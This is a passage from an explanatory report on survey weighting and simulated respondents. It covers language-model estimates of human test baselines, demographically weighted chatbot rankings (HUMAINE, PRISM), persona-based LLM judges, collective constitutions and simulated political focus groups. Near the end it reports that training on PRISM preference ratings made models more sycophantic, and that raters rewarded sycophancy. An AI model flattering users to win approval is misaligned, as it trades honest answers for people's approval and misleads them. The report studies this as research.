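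They point out that pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump, so a model may have a lot of information about his approval that doesn't come from the personas. Suppose the last poll in a model's training text had his approval at 41%, and it is now 39%. A model that repeated the old figure would be off by 2 points, about the same as the simulation's error of 2.1. Approval changes slowly enough for this to work even when the new poll appears after training ends. It wouldn't work for a question about a recent event, because the training text would have no earlier figure to repeat.

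Accuracy on a familiar question is weak evidence that a model can work out what each persona would think. Estimates that follow changes in opinion would be better evidence. Cerina looked for this in PoSSUM's five polls, but they were too few and too small to settle the matter. Another option is to forecast an election in which past results are a poor guide. In *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*, Alexander chose an Australian contest that the One Nation party's popularity had made unusually uncertain. Verasight's midterm project also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet been published.

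Verasight's results may not apply to every firm that sells synthetic respondents, because not all of them use its method. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, says in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* that his company starts with a large amount of data on, for instance, 5,000 people and predicts how they would answer another question. This is closer to the digital twins built from people's own answers than to personas built from census records. A company can answer its critics by publishing forecasts before the result is known. Civly promised such a test on seven contested New York congressional primaries. The day before the vote, dbarkhuff announced it in *Predicting Political Outcomes* as the first public trial of the firm's "Synthetic Polling".

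## Tests on human abilities and knowledge

AI developers often compare a model's test score with "human level". That level is an estimate about a population, and it depends on who took the test. Researchers often test whoever is easiest to reach, such as graduate students, colleagues or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay). Language models learn from web text what people can and can't do, so some researchers now ask a model to estimate how the rest of humanity would have scored.

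### Which people set the human level

Suppose 80% of university graduates and 30% of everyone else can solve a certain problem. If graduates make up 90% of the people tested but only 10% of the target population, the measured human score is 75%, while the true figure for the population is 35%. An AI model that solves the problem 60% of the time would score well below the people tested but well above the target population.

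Real benchmarks have a similar range between guessing and expert scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing among the four options would average 25%.

Benchmark reports often omit human results or say little about the people tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline (results from people on the same test). Of those, only one gave a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited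 them and what resources they could use. These details would show readers whose scores make up the human baseline, but weighting also requires separate results for each group.

Romero and colleagues collected five sets of human results that are much larger or better documented than most. They kept only questions that need no pictures.

| Test | Who took it |
|---|---|
| ICAR, reasoning puzzles | Mainly two online samples of about 97,000 and 145,000 people, with average ages of 26 and 25 |
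| PISA, school subjects | 15-year-olds at school in 57 countries |
| TIMSS, mathematics and science | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries |
| UK Biobank, reasoning in two minutes | 168,415 people in the UK, from a study that recruited ages 40 to 69 |
| ReliabilityBench, mixed tasks | 189 people in the US and UK, aged 19 to 78 |

Even ICAR's very large samples are far from representative. The smaller sample included people from 199 countries, but about 75% of them were in the United States, 66% were female and most were students.

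Romero and colleagues use everyone alive as their target population, including babies and people with dementia. They acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for an AI system to reach than if the target population were healthy, educated adults.

### Asking a model for the world's success rate

One PISA question gives the formula n / P = 140, where n is a man's steps per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres. Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, and the pupil has to work out his walking speed in metres per minute and kilometres per hour. (He takes 112 steps and covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour.) Only 19% of the pupils got it right.

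Romero and colleagues gave language models the question, the 19% and a description of the pupils, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions. They told the models to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting, cognitive decline and differences between countries, and to end each answer with a percentage.

They call this LLM-assisted poststratification, but it differs from the procedure that survey researchers use. Ordinary poststratification would calculate

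world success rate = Σ (group's share of the world × group's success rate).

Weighting normally takes population shares from a census and success rates from people who took the test. Here the model is given only the success rate for 15-year-olds. It has to supply the world's mix of ages and schooling, estimate everyone else's success rates and combine these into one number. PISA's pupils represent about 20 million 15-year-olds, roughly a quarter of 1% of humanity. No set of weights could make them represent pensioners or people who never went to school, because the sample contains neither group and so fails the overlap condition. The method is therefore a prediction that starts from a human result, and its accuracy depends on what the model has learned about people who never took the test.

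This method lets a model consider the content of each question, which matters because adults have probably forgotten more algebra than everyday arithmetic. A statistician would need new test results to make that distinction. The method is also cheap enough to use on the many benchmarks that have little human data. However, a researcher who disagrees with one of the model's assumptions can't change it and recalculate, as they could with a table of weights. Romero and colleagues keep the model's short explanation for each estimate, but these explanations don't include the weights needed to recalculate it.

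### A logarithmic scale of difficulty

Romero and colleagues convert the estimated success rates into levels of difficulty:

level = −log_B(p).

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, each level means a tenfold drop in the share who succeed. An item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, one that 1% can solve is at level 2, and one that only one person in 100,000 can solve is at level 5. If 19% of the world could work out Bernard's speed, the question would be at level 0.72. If only 5% could, it would be at 1.30.

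The aim is to put different tests and abilities on the same scale. A score of 70% on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 40% on another, but "solves most items that one person in 100 can solve" means the same thing on both.

Small errors in percentage points can be large errors on this scale. If the true rate is 60% and the model estimates 63%, the level is off by 0.02. If the true rate is 4% and the model estimates 1%, the level is off by 0.60, although both estimates are wrong by three points. The average error in points is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on hard items, which matter most when an AI system is far above the average person.

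Human data are also too limited to measure the difficulty of the hardest items. With 189 people, ReliabilityBench can't measure a nonzero success rate below 1 in 189, which corresponds to level 2.3. Difficulty above that level has to be extrapolated.

### Validation against known totals

Romero and colleagues tested the adjustment on samples whose overall results they knew. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it for the rate among everyone who took the test. They used five models, all since superseded, and 27 wordings of the prompt. In the table, "unadjusted" means using the group's own rate as the estimate for everyone.

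| | ICAR | PISA | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, models | 3.0–4.3 points | 8.7–11.2 points | 12.1–16.4 points |
| Average error, unadjusted | 6.8 points | not reported | 12.9 points |
| Correlation with true rates, models | 0.92–0.98 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Correlation with true rates, unadjusted | 0.95 | not reported | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models removed between 37% and 56% of the error. On TIMSS, only DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5 Chat reduced the error, by less than one point. The other three increased it by 2.5 to 3.5 points, and all five had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates.

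The TIMSS comparison is inexact because the unadjusted figures are averages across 87 countries or school systems, while the models' figures come from a selection covering 30 countries. Even so, only the ICAR results fit Romero and colleagues' conclusion that the method has low error and preserves the ranking of items.

ICAR was also an easier test of the method. The group was always part of the whole, so a large group's results already gave much of the answer. Women are 66% of the smaller ICAR sample, so if women and men differ by 10 points on an item, the women's rate is only 0.34 × 10 = 3.4 points from the overall rate. A single country contributes far less to the TIMSS total. Going from 15-year-olds to the whole world is more like the TIMSS task, but harder, because everyone who took TIMSS was a schoolchild of similar age. A better test would have the model predict one group's results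 from those of a separate group, such as people over 60 from people under 30.

ICAR and the released PISA and TIMSS questions are public, so the models may also have seen some of their success rates in training and recalled them. Models could not do this for a new benchmark.

### Cultural distance

The TIMSS averages combine countries with very different results. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries into two clusters by how well the models did when starting from each one. In the first, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59. In the second, which includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. The average errors were similar, at 13.8 points in the first cluster and 15.1 in the second.

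A correlation near zero is especially poor because the prompt already contained the country's own success rate on each item. Across all countries, those rates had an average correlation of 0.83 with the international ones. Unless that correlation was much lower in the second cluster, the models' adjustments removed most of the information about which items were hard.

Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works for populations close to the models' training text and gets predictably worse with cultural distance. That would fit the skew of web text towards English and rich countries. However, they formed the clusters from the models' results and didn't measure cultural distance independently, so they haven't tested the prediction. Finland also fits the explanation poorly. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models may misjudge when schools in Singapore, South Korea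 and Finland teach each topic relative to the others, which would be a problem with knowledge of school curricula rather than with culture in general.

This pattern is a serious problem for estimating world ability, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the models did best. An accurate adjustment therefore matters most for the populations where the method has the weakest support.

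### The step to the world population

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so nobody can check the final estimates. Romero and colleagues report the distance between each model's estimate for the world and the test-takers' success rate. They treat a large distance as poor accuracy, even though the world's success rate should differ from that of a sample of students. A model that repeated the test-takers' rate without adjusting it would have a distance of zero.

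The distances are more useful for measuring how much models disagree. If one model's estimates are 17 points from the test-takers' rates on average and another's are 34 points away, the two models' estimates must differ by at least 17 points on average. DeepSeek v3.1's estimates were the closest to the test-takers' rates on all four tests in the next table.

| Test | DeepSeek v3.1 | Model furthest away | Minimum disagreement |
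|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 16.6 points | 33.6 points (Grok 3) | 17.0 points |
| PISA | 13.2 points | 33.3 points (GPT-4.1) | 20.1 points |
| UK Biobank | 18.4 points | 41.2 points (Grok 3) | 22.8 points |
| TIMSS | 8.8 points | 44.5 points (GPT-4.1 and Llama 4) | 35.7 points |

Suppose 40% of test-takers solve an ICAR item, and two models estimate that the share for the world population is 17 and 34 percentage points lower, at 23% and 6%. These estimates put the item at levels 0.64 and 1.22, and the first implies that nearly four times as many people can solve it as the second. The estimated human level therefore depends heavily on which model a researcher chooses, even on ICAR, where the models did well in validation.

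Romero and colleagues then used the estimates to adjust an existing scale. In ADeLe, a 2025 framework by Zhou and colleagues, a language model rates how much each test item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each level meant a tenfold drop in human success. To check this for one ability, Romero and colleagues selected the items on which no other demand was higher. They averaged the difficulty implied by the world estimates at each rated level and fitted a straight line through those averages. The new base, which replaces 10, is 10 raised to the slope of that line.

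| Demand | New base | Drop in success over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time a competent person needs) | 32 | about 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

Under the original assumption, every drop in the last column would be 100-fold. The new bases suggest that one level means very different things for different abilities. Romero and colleagues conclude that, on the adjusted scales, current AI compares better with humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

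These bases are rough. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the slope for understanding other minds was negative, which would mean that harder items were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. A low base may also reflect the choice of tests. Exams for schoolchildren contain few problems that almost nobody can solve, so items rated as highly demanding may not be very hard relative to the whole scale.

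Errors in the world estimates affect the bases only if the errors change with difficulty. If a model's estimates are half the true success rates at every level, all the points move up by 0.30 and the slope stays the same. But if the estimates fall steadily from half the true rate at level 1 to an eighth at level 5, the slope rises by 0.15, and a true base of 5.1 comes out as 7.2. The validation can't rule out this kind of error, because it measured average errors in percentage points.

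Romero and colleagues deny that their approach is circular, comparing it to choosing a unit of length. People could adopt the average human foot as a unit and use it to measure feet, and then anything else. The analogy works for ranking AI systems, because a mistaken estimate of the world's success rate doesn't change which system solves harder items when all are measured on the same scale. It doesn't support the claim that a system is above human level, which is about real people and is wrong if the estimate is wrong. Comparing an AI system's knowledge with its spatial reasoning also requires accurate bases for both.

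### Simulated people who know too much

Romero and colleagues had models estimate how many people would answer a question correctly. In silicon sampling, the model instead has to answer as each person, and it can usually answer more factual questions correctly than that person could.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium, on which real people's guesses vary widely. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the simulated people's answers were far too accurate, an effect the paper calls "hyper-accuracy distortion". The effect was greater in larger models with more post-training, so better models don't necessarily simulate respondents more realistically.

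The problem still matters for surveys. In Pew's 2026 study of digital twins, Smith and colleagues devoted a chapter to how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. The data blog FlowingData reported that the best model in Verasight's first test almost never answered "don't know". That test asked about political opinions rather than facts, but a model that seldom expresses uncertainty will also have trouble representing people who don't know the answer to a factual question.

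Weighting can't correct for knowledge that all the personas share. Suppose 60% of graduates and 30% of other people know a fact, and graduates are 30% of the population. The true share who know it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39%. If 98% of simulated graduates and 96% of the others give the right answer, the correctly weighted estimate is 96.6%. Other weights would hardly help, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, here 96% and 98%.

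A human sample can correct the total, but then the model contributes almost nothing. In the extreme case where every persona answers correctly, both in the large file and for the people in the human sample, prediction-powered inference returns exactly the share of people in the sample who knew the answer. The interviews alone would have given the same figure.

Asking a model what percentage of people would answer correctly is more promising. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models estimated public opinion much better than they imitated it, and the same may be true of knowledge. A model that knows aluminium's melting point may also know that few people do. The ICAR results offer some support, but every prompt included a success rate from real people, so they don't show how well a model would estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has been asked yet.

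A model's excess knowledge could also distort its answers to opinion questions. A person who has never heard of a policy may answer from its name alone, while the model may draw on years of debate about it. Weighting by education would help only if less educated personas answered with less information. Awareness seems hard to simulate, given the large error on the Venezuela question in the study by Morris and colleagues.

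## Weighted human judgments in the evaluation and alignment of models

Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use such judgments to rank chatbots and train models. The judges are rarely a random sample of the people who will use the model, so the mix of judges can decide the winner. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, while 60% of older people prefer B. If 80% of the judges are under 35, A wins by 56% to 44%. If 30% are under 35, roughly the share among American adults, B wins by 54% to 46%.

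Real rankings of models also depend on who the judges are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced different orders for the top ten models.

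### HUMAINE's ranking model

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a chatbot ranking that corrects for the mix of judges. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies and so gains if developers come to value carefully recruited judges.

In one study, 23,404 people in the UK and the United States compared 28 models, all since superseded. The judges came from 22 strata, or groups recruited in similar numbers. Each country had three strata for age and four for ethnicity, and politics added three in the United States and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata. Each judge chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The judge then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as reasoning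 and communication style.

Raw win rates would be misleading, because the software paired models of similar strength and the best ones therefore faced harder opponents. HUMAINE instead gives each model a skill score, θ, and calculates model A's advantage over model B for a particular judge:

advantage η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3.

Here u is the sum of three adjustments, for the judge's age group, ethnicity and politics. If older judges like a model more than others do, its adjustment for that age group is positive. The advantage gives the chance of each outcome:

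P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

The number ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.22, two equally good models tie 10% of the time, which is about the real rate for the overall winner. With an advantage of 0.2, A would then win 54% of comparisons, tie 10% and lose 36%.

Each model took part in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum on average, so its raw win rate within a stratum has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Like MRP, HUMAINE deals with thin data by pulling the adjustments towards zero unless the judgments show consistent differences. It then weights the adjustments by population shares:

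population skill = θ + Σ (group's share × adjustment) / √3, summed over the groups for all three traits.

Because the adjustments are added together, this step needs only the totals for each trait, as raking does. Neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source, which Petrova and colleagues do not name.

They checked whether the effects of judges' traits could simply be added together by comparing how often different kinds of judges declared ties. Combinations of traits, such as age with ethnicity, explained between 7 and 50% of the variation left to divide between separate and combined effects. The largest departure from a simple sum was 2 percentage points in the United States and 8.5 in the UK, where some combinations were rare. This is only an indirect check on the ranking, because a group's tie rate doesn't show which models it prefers.

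### How much the census weights mattered

Age divided the judges most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The groups were similar in size, so chance alone can't easily explain why age stands out.

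Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Petrova and colleagues do not publish the ranking without census weights, so it is unknown how much the weights changed it. *HUMAINE* (2025), a post about an earlier release with 27 models, describes the differences between groups as too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

The study's design makes it likely that weighting will change the ranking only slightly. Before weighting, the skill score treats the groups within each trait as equally large. The three age groups each contain very roughly a third of adults, so weighting by age changes little, even though age had the largest effect on the judges' preferences. Weighting by ethnicity changes the mix much more, because White people are a majority in both countries, but ethnicity had the smallest effect on preferences. The same correction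 could change the ranking much more on a website where anyone can vote, because young users may be heavily overrepresented there.

The weights also leave out sex, education and income, and they cannot correct for any difference between people who do paid online studies and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

### Combining skewed ratings with simulated ones

Developers also ask language models to rate answers while playing a persona. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines such ratings with ratings from a skewed sample of people, using an estimator much like the one Tigre and Souto tested. The paper's version also accounts for skew in the conversations being rated. For example, the human ratings might come from young crowd workers judging simple conversations, while the developer wants to know what the public would think of complicated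 ones.

As before, a statistical model makes predictions, here from the rater's traits, the conversation and the persona's rating, and its weighted errors on the human ratings correct the average. Each error's weight is

weight = how many times as common such a case is in the target ÷ chance that the rater finishes.

If a given combination of rater and conversation type is twice as common in the target as in the human data, and half of those raters give up, each completed rating gets a weight of four. Dividing one uncertain estimate by another can produce erratic weights, so Guerdan and colleagues estimate the ratio directly.

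The method rests on five assumptions about the data. People with the same traits must rate the same content alike in both populations. The persona's rating may depend only on those traits, the content and unrelated random variation. Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a human rating. Once traits and content are known, whether a rater finishes must be unrelated to the rating. Every kind of case in the target population must also occur in the human data. Beyond these assumptions, the product of the prediction model's error and the weights' error must shrink fast enough as the data grow.

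The table shows two of the three tests, averaged over different amounts of skew, dropout and persona error. Coverage is again how often the 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | Error, helpfulness (1–100 scale) | Coverage | Error, harmfulness (1–4 scale) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
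| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Recalibrated PPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust estimates were the most accurate, but even the uncorrected human ratings were off by only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The main benefit was that the intervals reflected the remaining error much more accurately.

These tests were also partly artificial. In the helpfulness test, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. The harmfulness test used real human ratings, but the researchers created the persona ratings in the table by adding controlled errors to the human ones. They also tested persona ratings that GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini generated for the harmfulness data. These correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, and the doubly robust method still had better coverage than recalibrated PPI.

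Guerdan and colleagues leave to future research what happens when the assumptions fail, though Tigre and Souto's estimator did badly when people's answers affected whether they responded.

### Representative samples as a source of values

The PRISM project collected its data in late 2023 and recorded both who each rater was and what they preferred. It included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. The full dataset still had too many white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

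Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the two national samples to simulate panels choosing a model for everyone. They drew panels of participants at random, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. Panels of 10 chose unpopular models more often than panels of 100 did. In the United States, all-male panels also made worse choices for the population than mixed panels did.

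Anthropic asked the public for rules instead of ratings. At the time, the company trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model used to judge its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on possible rules or added their own. *C3AI* (2025) reports that researchers selected rules based on the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand. This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's existing list, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

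In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the public version's performance as equal to or even better than the other's. A representative vote guarantees representative input, but not that the model will follow the principles chosen. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

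OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of over 1,000 people worldwide with the company's existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reports that people largely agreed with the document and that it made changes where they didn't. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a much larger survey, with weighted answers from 51,993 Americans, but it measured attitudes to AI and did not supply training data.

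A representative sample can still give a skewed result if the options are too narrow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular advice for someone coping with a loss. Their choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English and averaged each model's scores over all the prompts. Almost all the averages leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as those of the models that leaned that way least.

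Developers usually offer judges two to four answers generated by such models. On average, sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time, so people who wanted one often could not express that preference. This resembles coverage error, but with answers missing instead of people, and weighting the judges cannot supply the missing answers. Asking a model to write four answers that reflect different values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons for a public training dataset.

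### Simulated judges checked against people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people can replace human judges. In the study, 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries each chatted with four models and ranked them. Two of the models had received extra training on the PRISM ratings. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic profile, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour. In one version it ranked the models after reading the person's conversations, and in the other it held the conversations itself before ranking.

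The overall rankings matched well, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. But these correlations cover only four models, and the version given real conversations reversed the top two. The table shows how well the simulations matched individuals. Its last row compares people's rankings with the scores they gave the same models.

| Source of the ranking | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
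| Random | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | about 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, person's conversations | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own scores | about 79% | 69% |

Part of the reason is that the order of the models influenced GPT-4o's rankings too much. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time, compared with 24% for people, and the last model best 7% of the time, compared with 29% for people. The researchers shuffled the order for every trial, so this error mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking but not for individuals.

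Weighting requires accurate rankings for each group, which are harder to produce than an accurate overall ranking but easier than matching individuals. The match for four models doesn't establish that the simulations can produce them. The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people did, and they rarely raised subjects like abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues note that newer simulation methods are more advanced than theirs.

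### When the average overrides a minority

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Better weights don't answer this objection. In the invented example below, two groups rate two models from 0 to 100.

| | Group A (80% of people) | Group B (20%) | Weighted average | Equal weight per group | Lowest rating |
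|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 20 | 68 | 50 | 20 |
| Model Y | 60 | 55 | 59 | 57.5 | 55 |

The weighted average is correct and favours X, which group B strongly dislikes. Similarly, in PRISM's American sample, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked better than those representative panels chose, but these choices left people who weren't white worse off.

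One response is to publish results for each group, though a developer who sees them still has to choose which model to release. HUMAINE's website lists the groups for which each model does best and worst, and scores how consistent each model's results are across all 22 groups. Guerdan and colleagues' method can also estimate the average for a single group, or how much people disagree.

Another option is to change how the judgments are combined. A max-min rule chooses the model whose lowest group rating is highest, which is Y in the example. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal that applies this idea to training. Giving every group equal weight also favours Y. HUMAINE's skill scores start with equal group weights, so its census weights make the ranking more representative but reduce the influence of small groups.

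Both rules depend on how researchers draw the groups. The max-min rule would still choose Y even if group B were 1% of the population and the other 99% rated X 20 points higher. It is also sensitive to noise. If HUMAINE's 22 strata all liked a model equally, the lowest raw win rate would typically be about 8 points below the average by chance, assuming the strata are independent.

Personalised models could avoid the need for a single winner. In the PRISM-X experiment, people rated a model trained on everybody's preferences 4.3 points higher than the original, on a 100-point scale. A model that also adapted to each person's past ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the original. Training on everybody's preferences without personalising therefore lowered the average rating by only 1.5 points, though the loss could be large for a minority.

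Some problems remain under any of these rules because judges in many groups may share the same tastes. Training on the PRISM ratings made models more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic models higher even after the researchers controlled for answer length. If every group rewards sycophancy, a model trained on their judgments will learn it however the developer weights the groups.

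## Simulated publics in policy work

Parties and governments want to know what voters think before choosing a message or policy, and a simulated public can provide an answer within hours. Polling firms have tried this in politics since at least 2024.

### Documented uses

During the 2024 UK general election campaign, the pollster Ipsos gave five AI personas speeches, manifestos, local candidates' statements and summaries of the debates, and tracked their voting preferences. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four of the five came to prefer a candidate from a new party after reading the local statements. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that all five decided to vote and that three chose their constituency's winner. In seats with two serious contenders, tossing a coin would pick at least three of the five winners half the time. Five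 personas are too few to weight to match an electorate, and Ipsos recommended them mainly for early creative work and for portraying groups of voters vividly.

Other firms have published simulated results as polls. 50+1 (2026), a site that collects polls, refuses to include such results and describes two releases from March 2026 that had no human respondents, one by Aaru and one by the Public Sentiment Institute. The news outlet Semafor reported in 2024 that Aaru was using AI agents in election work. Aaru says it creates its agents by feeding demographic and other data into a series of AI systems. This description doesn't show whether the agents as a group match the electorate on education, past vote or anything else.

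Gallup announced its research with Simile in May 2026. Simulated respondents, or agents, on one topic are grouped into an "agent bank". Marlar and Ritter write that the bank's combined answers approximate those of a random sample. They don't mention any weights, though the agents need them as much as the human panel they are based on.

In Gallup's early results, the agents' answers were close enough to people's to justify further research, especially on questions related to the original interviews. The announcement gives no error figures. Gallup still plans to test how well the agents reproduce differences between groups, how accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly the agents become outdated. Simile already advertises a platform based on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated". YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins to businesses.

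Some AI now entering polling interviews real people instead of simulating their answers. *It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), an article on synthetic voters, opens with a demonstration of Charlotte, a voice program from the research company Prime Radiant that conducts interviews by phone.

Governments' use of simulated publics is harder to document. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether agents driven by language models can believably stand in for people in simulated environments. As described there, this was research on the agents' behaviour, which is very different from consulting a simulated public about a policy.

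### Conditions for simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* proposes rules for when a political party may use simulated focus groups. If a party wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, Novelli and colleagues require a human group, even when little is at stake. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift away from their assigned views and lose minority positions. In a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the paper cites, simulated participants often repeated opinions and soon stopped producing new ones.

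A party may use simulation to compare messages or test how a message would hold up under attack. The conditions for this use depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Stakes | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist of messages | Personas written as prompts, with no data about voters |
| Limited and reversible | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Participants based on voter data, preferably adjusted after a round with real people |
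| High | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Participants adjusted after a round with real people, and tests on people before release |

Weighting is relevant to the middle row, where participants are "based on voter data". These include digital twins of individuals and synthetic populations that match the electorate's mix of traits. Campaigns sometimes build the synthetic populations with census totals, weighting and MRP. The scheme treats twins and synthetic populations as equally well grounded, although they can fail in different ways. A synthetic population can match official statistics almost perfectly and still give the wrong answers, as the Korean media panel did. Only the simulated options that involve real people include a check on the answers themselves.

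Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters prefer message A, with B second and C far behind. Three human groups then respond most strongly to B and raise doubts about A that did not appear in the simulation. The party uses simulation again to find weaknesses in B, revises it and tests it on people again before buying advertisements. Because the results are invented, the example shows how the procedure would work but is not evidence that it works. The party is also stricter than the rules require, since it treats simulated participants based on voter data as insufficient for a decision with limited stakes.

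Tests on people can catch a bad message that the simulation ranked highly, but a good message that it ranked too low never reaches those tests. If the simulation had ranked B last, the party might have dropped its best message without showing it to any voters. A party could estimate how often this happens by including a few randomly chosen rejected messages in the tests on people.

Parties can also misuse simulations that are technically sound. Because simulations are easy to repeat, a faction could rerun one until it got the result it wanted. Novelli and colleagues therefore recommend that parties document each simulation, have one team commission it and another interpret it, give someone the power to demand a human group, and pay for an outside audit when the stakes are high. They would forbid three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, refining messages meant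 to keep people from voting, and optimising disinformation. They acknowledge that these prohibitions would need to be enforced.

They also worry that parties will gradually lose the ability to interpret human groups. A party that relies on simulations for several elections may no longer have people with enough practice to notice when participants are agreeing out of politeness. But they accept that even simulated focus groups might be a net gain for parties that could never afford real ones.

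### Professional standards

Survey researchers disagree less about these methods than the range of products might suggest. *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) treats the replacement of human respondents as a real risk. It describes the change as unusually fast, but argues for a measured response because the field has adapted to new technology before. Five of the paper's nine authors also served on AAPOR's task force, and one of those five, Jenny Marlar, co-wrote Gallup's announcement, so the agreement between these documents is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

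The task force considers testing a questionnaire before people receive it the least risky use of simulated answers, filling in missing answers riskier, and replacing all respondents the riskiest. Rothschild and colleagues compare filling in missing answers with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which also produces estimates for groups with few respondents but uses a statistical model whose assumptions others can inspect. A prompted language model may go beyond the human data in ways that nobody can trace, especially for groups that are rare or absent in the survey. The task force avoids the term "synthetic sample" because no sampling takes place.

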